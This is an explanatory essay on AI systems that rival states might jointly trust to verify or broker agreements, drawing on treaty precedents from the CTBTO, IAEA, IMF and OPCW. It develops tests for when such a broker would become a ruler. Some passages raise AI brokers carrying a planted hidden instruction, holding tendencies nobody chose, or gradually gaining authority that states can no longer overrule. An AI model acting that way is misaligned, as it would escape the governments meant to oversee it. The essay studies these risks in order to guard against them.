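# How AI systems trusted to verify and broker agreements between states could gain binding global authority

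## What would rival states use an AI broker for?

An AI broker is an AI system that rival states jointly accept to monitor, mediate or administer an agreement between them. A system, or part of one, that checks whether the parties are keeping the agreement is an AI verifier. No AI system holds either role today. States already give such work to human bodies such as inspectorates, secretariats and courts, and people who propose AI for it usually have those bodies in mind. A broker would become a ruler if its decisions bound states without their fresh consent and the states could no longer in practice overrule it, dismiss it or leave. Whether that could happen depends a good deal on what the states originally wanted from it.

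### Why rivals struggle to make agreements

Two rival states may both prefer a limit on some weapon to a race for it, and still fail to agree on one. Each fears that it will keep its word while the other cheats. (Theories that treat war as failed bargaining give this same inability to make a believable promise a large part.)

Whether a state gains by cheating on an agreement depends heavily on how likely it is to be caught. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement both sides keep is worth 4 to each of them, that secret cheating is worth 10, and that a cheat loses 5 if the other side finds out. If the chance of discovery is p, cheating is worth 10(1 − p) − 5p on average, which is less than 4 once p is above 0.4. Checks can therefore miss some violations and still deter cheating, as long as they catch enough to make it worth less on average than keeping the agreement, and each side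 believes that the other has made the same calculation.

Inspection raises the chance of discovering violations, but it can also expose secrets. An inspector who enters a factory to count missiles also sees how the factory makes them. If that exposure would harm a state more than the agreement would benefit it, the state is better off not signing. Inspecting an AI company raises the same problem. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists what the parties would want to keep secret: model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training and customer data, evaluation sets, and details of unrelated infrastructure. Rivals can stay deadlocked for years because one side often refuses the checks that would reassure the other.

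### Four jobs for a third party

Outsiders can help in several ways, and it pays to keep them apart, since they call for very different amounts of power.

Verification means finding out whether a party is complying. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, carries out treaty-based inspections in China alongside two Chinese nuclear authorities. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post on how AI treaties might fail, offers this arrangement as a possible precedent. Mediation means helping the parties find terms, without the power to impose them. US President Jimmy Carter did this at Camp David in 1978, taking drafts back and forth between the Egyptian and Israeli leaders until they signed.

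In arbitration the parties promise beforehand to accept a third party's decision. Britain and the United States did so over the damage that British-built Confederate warships had done during the American Civil War, and in 1872 a tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million. Enforcement means penalizing a breach. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations Security Council imposed a trade embargo on it.

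In the calculation above, verification raises the chance that cheating is discovered, and enforcement increases what the cheat loses. A mediator looks for terms that make the agreement worth more to both sides, while an arbitrator decides whether an act was a breach. A state can ignore a mediator with few consequences, but it breaks a promise if it ignores an arbitrator. One job could lead to another. An AI that had monitored an agreement for ten years would hold most of the evidence in any dispute about it, which would make it a convenient choice of arbitrator. This is an inference, since nobody has run such a system.

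States usually delegate this kind of work to a secretariat, a permanent staff that runs an agreement's daily business on terms the states set. The staff soon know the details better than the governments they answer to, and they may want things those governments do not, such as a bigger budget or their own interpretation of the agreement. This is the principal–agent problem. It probably applies to an AI in some form, because although an AI has no career to protect, its developers have interests, and training can leave a model with tendencies nobody chose.

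### What an AI might add

Rival states would want an AI verifier for its speed and scale. It could continuously check satellite images, customs records and sensor logs from every site and flag a discrepancy within minutes, whereas human inspectors visit only a sample of sites on particular days.

The more unusual attraction of an AI broker is that states can erase its memory, which could help them protect secrets. A human inspector cannot unlearn what a factory looked like. With an AI model, the parties could run a copy on secret material inside a sealed facility, let out only a short answer, and then delete the copy. Amodo describes a related principle called "structured transparency", in which the parties define a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check and withhold everything else. Building such a system is a hard engineering problem, and Amodo counts proof of secure erasure among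 the supporting technologies that some schemes need. Without that proof, rivals would have to trust each other's promises to delete the copy.

Rival states could also use an AI broker to have both sides treated identically. Every human inspector has a nationality, and governments notice it. The same model with the same instructions could examine both parties' records, and either party could rerun it with the countries' names swapped to see whether the result changes. This would catch crude favouritism, but not a hidden instruction that the builder had planted to take effect only in rare circumstances, or a rule that looks even-handed but falls harder on one side's industry.

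Nobody has yet shown that two hostile governments can both satisfy themselves that a model has no hidden loyalty, or that a model's judgement stays reliable when a well-funded state is trying to fool it. No government has yet had to decide whether to accept a finding against itself from such a system, and that political question may well be harder than the technical ones.

### The Biological Weapons Convention proposal

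The most prominent official call for an AI verifier came from US President Donald Trump. He told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would bring other countries together to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with a new AI verification system "that everyone can trust".

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its 189 member states to develop disease as a weapon, but as of November 2026 it had no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, gives two reasons for the long stalemate over verification. The first is that in 2001 the United States refused to support a verification proposal that negotiators had spent years on, and discussion has made little progress since. The second is that the equipment and processes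 for making a medicine can also make a weapon, so an observer cannot readily tell a legitimate laboratory from a covert programme.

The dual-use problem ought to temper hopes for AI here, because reading ambiguous evidence faster does not make it less ambiguous. Comparing many sources might reveal a pattern that no single site shows, and Fluegel mentions scanning open sources for hints of covert programmes as a possible use. But he reports that no expert sees a way for AI tools to close the gap by themselves. He puts more weight on the politics. Washington had dropped its usual reluctance, and Moscow called the idea "brilliant".

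Not much has followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a disarmament specialist who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, reports that Trump gave the subject less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. At the treaty's December 2025 meetings in Geneva, the United States submitted no working paper but held a lunchtime side event on 15 December. There, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed uses for AI: helping governments fill in their voluntary reports, flagging worrying research, watching supply chains, detecting outbreaks early and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. When an NGO representative asked how anyone would establish that an AI verifier works and how to maintain confidence in it, the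 speakers sidestepped the question.

Almost everything on DiNanno's list would help states do their own reporting and policing, and none of it would have an AI judge whether a government is in breach. The speech itself had treated verification and enforcement as one job by promising to enforce the treaty through a verification system, but a finding of cheating leads to punishment only if some state or body acts on it.

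The wider negotiations were also stuck. Russia blocked the agenda of the December meeting of member states, which ended after one day. A working group had a draft proposal for a new group on compliance and verification, which might have considered legally binding measures. But the working group failed to finish its report and scheduled three more weeks of sessions for 2026.

Who builds the verifier also matters. Fluegel suggests that Washington might stay interested if it saw the treaty as a channel for exporting American AI technology. This is shrewd advice for holding an administration's attention, but relying on American technology gives Beijing a reason to suspect a verifier that both rivals must trust.

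### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The two leading AI powers have agreed on something much more modest. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, after a summit in Washington between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, both governments announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and another round of dialogue in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly the same apart from vocabulary. The White House writes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

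US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China AI dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

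Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the arrangement with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War rather than with arms control, because it has no means of verification or enforcement. Those measures were voluntary steps by which rivals shared more information to avoid accidental escalation. The arrangement involves none of the four jobs, since one government reports an incident and the other decides for itself whether to believe the report.

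Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more definite, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's summary, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026). Neither AsiaOne's report nor the Chinese summary mentions a November session of the dialogue itself.

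Xi's formula is broader than Bessent's, and it also bears on AI brokers, though probably neither man had them in mind. It is compatible with an AI verifier that reports to human officials, but much harder to reconcile with an AI arbitrator whose rulings governments had to obey.

Even modest cooperation requires a counterpart to talk to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that responsibility in China is split among at least eight ministries, agencies and services, and that no Chinese body has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The roadmap predicts a process of at least one to two years that leads to a mix of expert channels and political oversight rather than a single arms-control treaty.

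### Agreements about AI

Most current proposals are for agreements *about* AI, in which AI is what gets inspected. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the US and China restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research. They make verification central because the parties do not trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of checks for rules on large-scale AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware and others only after heavy investment. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that developers' reports about their own systems do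 not replace outside checks, which applies to the US-China channel too.

The Safe AI Forum, which works on international AI safety, published the newest contribution, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on 24 November 2026. Shih, Song and ten colleagues examine how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discuss three approaches they regard as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

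Related work suggests roughly what each label covers. "Oversight" seems to mean people and institutions with access, such as the auditors in the United Nations brief. On "proof", *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong, on the site of a Tsinghua University research centre, explains that modern cryptography can show an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. "Infrastructure" seems to mean the chips and data centres that run models, where hardware could provide evidence of what a developer has done.

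Each mechanism has a clear weakness. Auditors see much that a state would like to hide, a proof can settle only a claim that can be stated exactly, and a monitoring device helps only as far as both sides trust its maker. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

Rival states could use an AI broker to check compliance with an agreement to restrain AI. Large data centres produce far more records than people can read, and someone has to decide whether an odd pattern in them is forbidden training or ordinary business. Governments that already use AI for their own analysis might well give it that job too, and they would then depend on an AI to determine who had broken the agreement. The agreement does not require an AI broker, since human auditors could check it with cryptographic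 proofs and sealed instruments, without any machine exercising judgement over a state.

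## What separates a broker from a ruler?

An AI that only counted missiles for two rivals would have far less power than one that could fine them, and many roles lie in between. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) distinguish eight types of authority that states give to international bodies, including research and advice, monitoring, adjudication and legislation. In their account, how much a state gives away also depends on the legal effect of the body's acts and the body's independence.

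*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) ranks such powers on two scales. The scale for disputes runs from pure political bargaining, through mediation and arbitration, to courts with binding rulings. The scale for making and applying rules runs from a forum for negotiations to binding regulations and centralized enforcement.

### Seven functions in order of power

The table combines these ideas into a single ordering. Its hypothetical example is two states that have agreed to cap the computing power used to train any one AI model and use an AI broker to administer the cap.

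| Function | What the broker does | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Records the electricity use of every large data centre | Knowledge that the parties may lack |
| Reporting it | Tells both governments that one site used three times the power its owner declared | Influence over what governments notice |
| Finding a breach | Concludes that the site ran a forbidden training job | A judgement on a state's conduct |
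| Interpreting the text | Decides that further training of an old model counts towards the cap | A say in what the states promised |
| Settling a dispute with binding effect | Orders the state to delete the model | A duty to obey |
| Imposing a penalty | Suspends the state's chip imports | A cost for disobeying |
| Changing the rules | Lowers the cap | Duties that no party accepted at signing |

Interpreting an agreement ranks above finding a breach because an interpretation applies to later events, not just the one in dispute. The two overlap, since finding a breach requires interpreting the text. Judgement also enters at lower ranks than the table shows, because a broker that reports only "significant" discrepancies decides which ones to withhold from governments.

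When states interpret a vague rule themselves, each can read it to suit itself, but when they delegate the interpretation to a third party, the vagueness gives that party more power, as Abbott and colleagues point out. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for precise definitions of every crime to limit the authority it was delegating.

### Delegating and pooling

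A state can lose control of a decision to other states as well as to a broker. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes delegation, in which states grant authority to an independent body, from pooling, in which they decide jointly under rules that may let a majority outvote one of them. A state that delegates risks the body pursuing its own agenda, while a state that pools authority risks losing a vote on something that matters.

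States can give an international organization authority by delegating powers to its staff or by pooling their own, which means accepting majority votes instead of keeping vetoes. Across 72 international organizations in 2010, Hooghe and Marks found almost no correlation between delegation and pooling (0.02). The International Maritime Organization, which sets shipping rules, decides much by majority vote but gives its staff little beyond secretarial work. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, but the governments keep their vetoes over final decisions. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) reports that even specialists often conflate delegation and pooling.

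In an agreement between two rival states, neither can outvote the other, so a broker with a casting vote would decide every question on which they disagreed. In a council of fifty states, a majority could usually decide without the broker.

### Four tests

The following tests are a synthesis. They draw on both of these frameworks, but neither Abbott and colleagues nor Hooghe and Marks propose them.

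*Can the body bind a state without fresh consent?* States consent to a treaty when they join it. Fresh consent means that a state also agrees to the particular decision, knowing what it is. A mediator needs fresh consent for every settlement, while a court with compulsory jurisdiction can bind a state without it.

*Can it decide the limits of its own powers?* Hooghe and Marks describe legal authority as circumscribed, meaning that rules specify who has authority over whom, and for what. If the body itself settles disputes about those rules, a state that accuses it of overstepping must bring the complaint to that same body.

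*Can it act against the strongest party?* If a body can discipline only the weaker states, it may be serving the strongest state rather than ruling, though the weaker states might not notice much difference.

*Can states dismiss the AI system or leave it without unacceptable harm?* Abbott and colleagues note that most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. But a state with no other way to monitor its rival can make little use of that right.

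The questions about consent and exit come from the definition of a ruler. The other two test whether anyone could overrule the body, either by citing its mandate or by being too powerful to coerce. The answers for a full ruler would be yes, yes, yes and no. It might still rule over very little, because the questions do not measure how many subjects or states its authority covers. Only a body with those answers on every important subject, over every state, would resemble what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

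### Legal and practical authority

A body has legal authority when rules give it the right to decide and oblige others to obey. It has practical authority when others do as it indicates because refusing would harm them too much, whether or not any rule requires them to comply. Credit-rating agencies have practical authority. They cannot order a government to cut spending, but a downgrade can raise its borrowing costs.

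An institution can have legal authority without practical authority. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the ruling and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

Modest functions can also give an organization practical authority. Abbott and colleagues write that organizations that monitor states and publish their findings create "implicit sanctions" for any state that wants a reputation for keeping its word. Their other example is the World Bank, whose policies on matters such as environmental assessment become legally binding once they are part of a loan agreement, and a government that badly needs the loan has little choice but to accept them.

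The tests must therefore cover both kinds of authority. Tests based only on what a treaty permits would miss a broker whose advice no government could safely ignore.

### The nuclear test-ban organization

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect them, with 307 of 337 planned facilities working in February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). By September, 179 states had ratified the treaty, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). It is still not in force because all 44 states on a list of countries that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s must ratify it first, and nine had not done so as of February 2026.

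The founders divided the labour so that the staff supply evidence and governments judge it. The organization's data centre turns raw signals into bulletins and screens out events that look natural, such as earthquakes. The treaty's protocol, reproduced in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CTBT*, leaves "final judgements" on the nature of any event to the member states. They receive both the raw data and the bulletins. They can have the centre apply their own screening criteria or install their own software, and they can get help building data centres at home. This supports their national verification capacity, meaning a state's own satellites, inspectors, analysts and tools for judging whether others comply.

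A dispute in February 2026 illustrated the division. US officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied in a statement on 6 February that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test (CTBTO, 2026). Eleven days later, after more questions from the media, he added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which it can identify a test, and the data alone could not establish their cause.

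Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, was much more certain. He saw "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but an explosion, NDTV reported. China denied having tested, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Each government reached its own conclusion, and the organization had no power to choose between them. Floyd's wording still mattered, because a body that reports evidence has some influence even when it doesn't rule on it. His first statement could be read as clearing China, and his second reopened the question, although both relied on the same recordings.

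If the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) entered into force, its staff would remain under political control. A conference of all member states would approve the budget and appoint the director-general for four years, renewable once. A member that suspected a test could request an inspection, which would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 states on an executive council. If the council approved, the suspected state would have to admit the inspectors.

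The treaty would thus let other governments bind a state without its further consent. This is pooling, and it gives the staff no such power. The staff also cannot expand their own mandate. Disputes about the treaty's meaning go to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent, and a single negative vote defeats an amendment. A member can leave on six months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests require it.

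The test of the strongest party gives different results on paper and in practice. No state has a veto on the executive council, so on paper 30 votes could send inspectors to Nevada or Xinjiang. In practice, the United States and China have signed but not ratified the treaty, and inspections cannot begin until they ratify it. For now, inspectors can only hold exercises. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries staged a mock inspection in Namibia, Floyd told Kommersant in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026).

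An AI verifier that did only the data centre's job would be far from ruling, provided that governments could still check its work. That may be difficult. The centre screens events using published criteria that any competent seismologist can reapply. If a learned model screened them instead, and nobody could reconstruct how it reached its results, states would keep the final judgement but have much less to base it on. This is an inference from how the centre works now, and better tools for explaining models might weaken it.

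### A report that triggers sanctions

A monitor's report of a violation could trigger sanctions automatically. States have built both parts of such a mechanism in their dealings with Iran over its nuclear programme, but have never connected them.

The UN Security Council has attached a legal consequence to a monitor's report. In 2015 it endorsed a deal that limited Iran's nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Under paragraph 7 of its resolution 2231, seven earlier resolutions would terminate when the Council received a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency that Iran had taken certain steps. The agency submitted the report on 16 January 2016, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference site on the Council's practice. The Council had decided in advance what would follow from the report, and the agency itself had no power to lift sanctions.

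The other half was the "snapback", which would restore the old sanctions 30 days after a participant in the deal notified the Council of a significant breach, unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member can ordinarily veto new sanctions, but here a veto could only block the relief. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) explains that the drafters intended this.

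On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran. Russia disputed their right to do so, UN News (2025) reported. A draft resolution to keep the sanctions relief won four votes, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. China and Russia voted for it but could not stop the sanctions from returning on 28 September, the date given in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

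In the snapback, three governments made the accusation. If an AI verifier's finding replaced their notification, the verifier would formally only be reporting facts, but its report would impose a penalty. The verifier would then bind the accused state without that state's new consent and without needing legal power to command anyone.

How far the verifier could set its own limits would depend on the wording of the trigger. The agency's 2016 report covered a list of specific actions in an annex to the deal, so the agency had little discretion. A trigger such as "significant non-performance", the phrase used against Iran, would leave the verifier to decide what was significant, and therefore when its own power applied.

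The strongest party might still escape punishment, because sanctions depend on other governments applying them, and few would choose to cut off the largest economy. Dismissing the verifier could also be difficult. The parties could agree to rewrite the trigger, but a state that had just benefited from a finding would have good reason to refuse. Such a verifier could plausibly rule the weaker parties but not the strongest. An AI could also leave less time for diplomacy than the snapback, which allowed 30 days. It could report a violation within minutes, and the penalty would follow at once unless the negotiators had built in a delay.

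### A chip that refuses forbidden work

Hardware could remove the interval between detecting a violation and enforcing the rule. A chip designed to block forbidden training jobs would do both in one operation, so the accused would have no report to contest beforehand. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

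Such a chip would constrain a state without the state's further consent. But if its rule were permanently fixed, the chip could not expand its own powers. It would apply the rule the states had agreed to, including any mistakes in it. Remote updates create the danger, because whoever can issue them can change what every chip permits. If anyone ruled under this arrangement, it would be the holder of the update key, which could be a government, a manufacturer or an AI broker.

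The remaining tests would depend on who makes the chips. A state with its own chip industry could build unrestricted ones, but an importer might have to replace most of its data centres to leave the arrangement.

### A matter of degree?

One could object that no line separates a broker from a ruler. Abbott and colleagues would lend this some support, since they treat delegation as a matter of degree and see "no bright line" around legalized institutions. Leaving an arrangement also gets harder gradually, and nobody could name the day when it became too hard.

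Several of the tests depend on design choices with yes-or-no answers, though the objection is right about costs. These choices include whether a decision takes effect if governments do nothing, whether one state can block an amendment, and whether the holder of an update key needs a second signature. Negotiators' choices on these points determine who must persuade whom in a dispute. For example, Russia and China needed nine votes and no Western veto to save Iran's sanctions relief. Under the Council's ordinary procedure for new sanctions, either of them could have blocked the measure alone.

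The tests of exit and of the strongest party give less clear answers, and a state may learn the answer only when it tries to refuse. The tests can still detect a gradual shift in power. For example, a government that closes its own seismic analysis office because the international bulletins are good enough will find it harder to dispute the next bulletin it dislikes, even though no treaty has changed. States using an AI broker would therefore have to repeat the tests for as long as it operated, including in years when it gave them no trouble.

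## How have international secretariats and inspectorates outgrown their mandates?

Mission creep is the growth of a body's tasks or powers beyond what its founders gave it, and it often happens without any change to the founding treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency exists to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that states do not divert it to weapons. Yet Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, estimates from job advertisements that only about 60% of its staff's work concerns energy. Health, the environment and agriculture take up much of the rest.

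Most growth of this sort doesn't threaten any state's sovereignty. An agency that uses nuclear techniques to breed better seeds has taken on a new task, but it has no power over the government whose farmers plant them. A broker could become a ruler only by gaining powers, for instance by judging conduct that it had previously only recorded. International bodies have sometimes gained powers in this way, and scholars disagree about who was responsible.

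### Four explanations

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore argued that international organizations outgrow their mandates because they are bureaucracies. People defer to officials who apply impersonal rules and know a subject well, which gives those officials authority that states did not grant them. They use it to define categories, such as who counts as a refugee or what counts as development. Once an agency has defined a problem, more work by that agency can easily look like the solution. Barnett and Finnemore report that every detailed field study they found contradicted the view of international organizations as passive instruments.

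The principal–agent account gives states a larger role because they keep the right to take back a delegated task, as Lenz, Ceka and colleagues note in *Discovering cooperation* (2022). On this view, an organization grows because governments asked it to, or because they found its growth tolerable and restraining it troublesome. Barnett and Finnemore object that the theory works only if the analyst can specify beforehand what the staff want. An analyst who infers the staff's wishes from their behaviour can explain any outcome after the fact.

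Staff can also extend their reach by founding new organizations. Liu credits the political scientist Tana Johnson with showing how existing bodies create "progeny" to expand their influence, and Barnett and Finnemore note that most new intergovernmental organizations now come from older ones. This can take years. In 1946 John Boyd Orr, the first head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, proposed a world food board, but the United States and Britain rejected the idea. By the time the World Food Programme began in 1961, the United States had come to support sending surplus food abroad through the UN.

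In the early 1990s UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, took up bioethics, an unlikely subject given its mandate. It had no specialists in the field, and the subject fitted other organizations better. Its officials brought in outside experts, who gave the agency the knowledge to act and kept a sensitive subject from becoming a political dispute. Member states adopted its declaration on bioethics in 2005. The officials probably would not have succeeded if governments had already been deadlocked over the issue.

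### What evidence would tell them apart

These accounts predict different sequences of events, though any of them can usually be made to fit a single episode. If states steer growth, they should request, vote for or fund new work before it begins, and the work should shrink when powerful governments lose interest. If expertise drives growth, organizations should expand into areas their staff know about, even where the strongest member state is indifferent. Johnson's account predicts that officials will circulate designs before governments have a position. A repeat of the UNESCO case would begin with the recruitment of outsiders.

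Staff who correctly guess what a powerful government wants are hard to distinguish from independent staff in the archives, because they never need instructions. Liu thinks this usually happens, with senior officials taking the initiative but choosing subjects that they expect the organization's most powerful member to reward with attention and money.

Liu interviewed 14 staff members with experience across 11 organizations and collected 630,500 job advertisements that 234 organizations published between 2007 and 2024. A language model trained on 3,106 advertisements that Liu had classified by hand sorted the full collection by subject. Liu then compared organizations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In organizations whose largest member economy had begun to stress AI in its UN speeches, the share of advertised work on telecommunications and AI rose by about 24 percentage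 points relative to a control group of organizations that work on distant subjects, such as the Interafrican Bureau for Animal Resources. Other organizations showed no significant change.

In the year after Donald Trump's election in November 2016, however, development organizations whose largest member economy was the United States cut the climate share of their advertised work by about 26 percentage points. Liu also checked whether state funding explained the expansion. Across 90 organizations, donations reserved for climate work did not predict more climate work a year later.

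The results fit Liu's mixed account better than either pure one, though some of the choices behind them are debatable. Liu measured power by GDP alone, and classified the United States, China and Indonesia by judgement as not prioritizing international AI governance, although all three had mentioned AI in their speeches. The jump in "telecommunications and AI" must be mostly telecommunications, since AI made up a fraction of 1% of advertised work overall. The absence of reserved donations does not rule out private requests from a finance ministry. The main limitation is that job advertisements can show what staff work on but not whether anyone has to obey them.

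### The IMF's loan conditions

The International Monetary Fund lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Its 1944 founding articles did not clearly allow it to demand policy changes in return. The United States, the main source of usable money, wanted such conditions, and in 1952 the Fund's executive board adopted a plan for lending on agreed terms. Governments choose the board and have votes roughly in proportion to their financial stakes, so a powerful state drove this first step.

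Staff economists then supplied much of the content of the Fund's conditions. In 1957 Jacques Polak, of the Fund's research department, published a model that linked a country's payments deficit to the growth of domestic credit. With this model, a ceiling on credit could pass for a technical remedy when it might otherwise have looked like a foreign demand. This closely fits the mechanism Barnett and Finnemore describe. Member states did not write conditions into the Fund's articles until an amendment that took effect in 1969, long after the practice had become routine.

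In 1979 the International Monetary Fund's board told staff to confine binding loan conditions mostly to broad economic totals, but over the next two decades the conditions spread into privatization, trade rules and banking law. Creditor governments were partly responsible. US Treasury Secretary James Baker called in 1985 for loans tied to structural reform, and the Fund opened a lending facility for that purpose the following year. In January 1998 Indonesia, desperate for money during the Asian financial crisis, promised the Fund it would dismantle a monopoly on cloves. After heavy criticism, the board issued narrower guidelines in 2002 and abolished binding structural conditions in 2009.

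The International Monetary Fund's practical authority over a country depended on how much that country needed to borrow, so it was greatest over countries in crisis and close to nil over those that did not need a loan.

The Fund also reviews the economies of members that owe it nothing, and these reviews now cover more subjects. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024) lists inequality, health, demographics and cyber risks among the newer areas that the board has endorsed, and notes that staff have already extended their work to AI. The desire for a bigger budget explains little of this expansion. The managing director's statement on the evaluation (IMF, 2024) reports its finding that the real budget stayed flat from 2003 to 2023 and that staff covered the new work with savings, reallocated resources and overtime.

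The leaders' wish to stay relevant explains more of the IMF's wider scope. Former senior officials told Liu that when the Fund had few borrowers, its leaders looked for other things to do. Governments' representatives on the board welcomed the finding that the wider scope was consistent with the Fund's legal framework, according to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024). But US officials had complained in 2023 that the Fund should not be expert on climate, and in 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "we must make the IMF the IMF again".

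### The nuclear inspectors after Iraq

Before 1991, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at a site they had been visiting. They could search for it because UN Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991 gave them access to almost anywhere in the defeated country, which no other state had to allow.

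The discovery showed that checking declared material was not enough. Hans Blix, the agency's director-general, asked governments for wider access and more information, including intelligence (similar cooperation later led to accusations that UN inspectors in Iraq had aided spying). In February 1992 the agency's board of member states confirmed that inspectors could already demand a special inspection of an undeclared site. The agency demanded one in North Korea a year later, after seeing American satellite photographs. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

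Agency staff then drew up a broader reform plan and divided it by legal basis. They could carry out one part under the safeguards agreements that states had already signed, and began doing so in 1995. The other part needed new consent, so in May 1997 the board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol, which binds only states that have accepted it.

| Measure | Legal basis | Whose agreement it needed |
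|---|---|---|
| Searching almost anywhere in Iraq | Resolution 687 | The Security Council's |
| Special inspections of undeclared sites | Existing safeguards agreements | The board's confirmation |
| Swabbing for traces of nuclear material where inspectors already had access | Existing safeguards agreements | The board's backing |
| Using satellite images and published information | Existing safeguards agreements | The board's backing |
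| Declarations about uranium mines, equipment makers and research without nuclear material | Additional Protocol | Each state's |
| Short-notice access to other buildings and places | Additional Protocol | Each state's |

The boundary between the two parts was open to dispute. The earlier rule asked states to submit the design of a new plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the board asked them to submit it as soon as they decided to build the plant. The agency treated this change as applying existing agreements. Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 and stopped applying it in 2007, and the agency replied that a state could not drop the rule on its own.

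Responsibility for the expansion was shared. Iraq's deception created the demand for it, the staff wrote the options, and the board chose among them. No individual state had to accept the most intrusive measures. The staff had influence because they sorted the measures, and any measure they could credibly place under existing agreements did not need new consent. The principal–agent account fits the votes well, but it would miss how much the staff had framed the choices before governments voted.

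### The chemical weapons inspectors' power to name the guilty

In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began investigating reports of chemical attacks in Syria. Its fact-finding mission could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In 2015 the Security Council created a separate joint UN-OPCW body to identify those responsible. That body blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in late 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the extension of the body's mandate.

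Britain and its allies then called a special session of the conference of all the treaty's members, where no state has a veto. When the conference cannot reach consensus, it decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. On 27 June 2018 it voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against, arguing that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the decision went beyond the treaty. Supporters pointed to a clause that lets the conference take the measures needed to ensure compliance.

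A single negative vote defeats an amendment to the treaty, so Russia would have blocked one. The majority avoided this veto by presenting the new power as a use of the conference's existing authority. Russia then tried to block the organization's budget in November and lost that vote too. In April 2020 the new investigation team issued its first report, which held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017.

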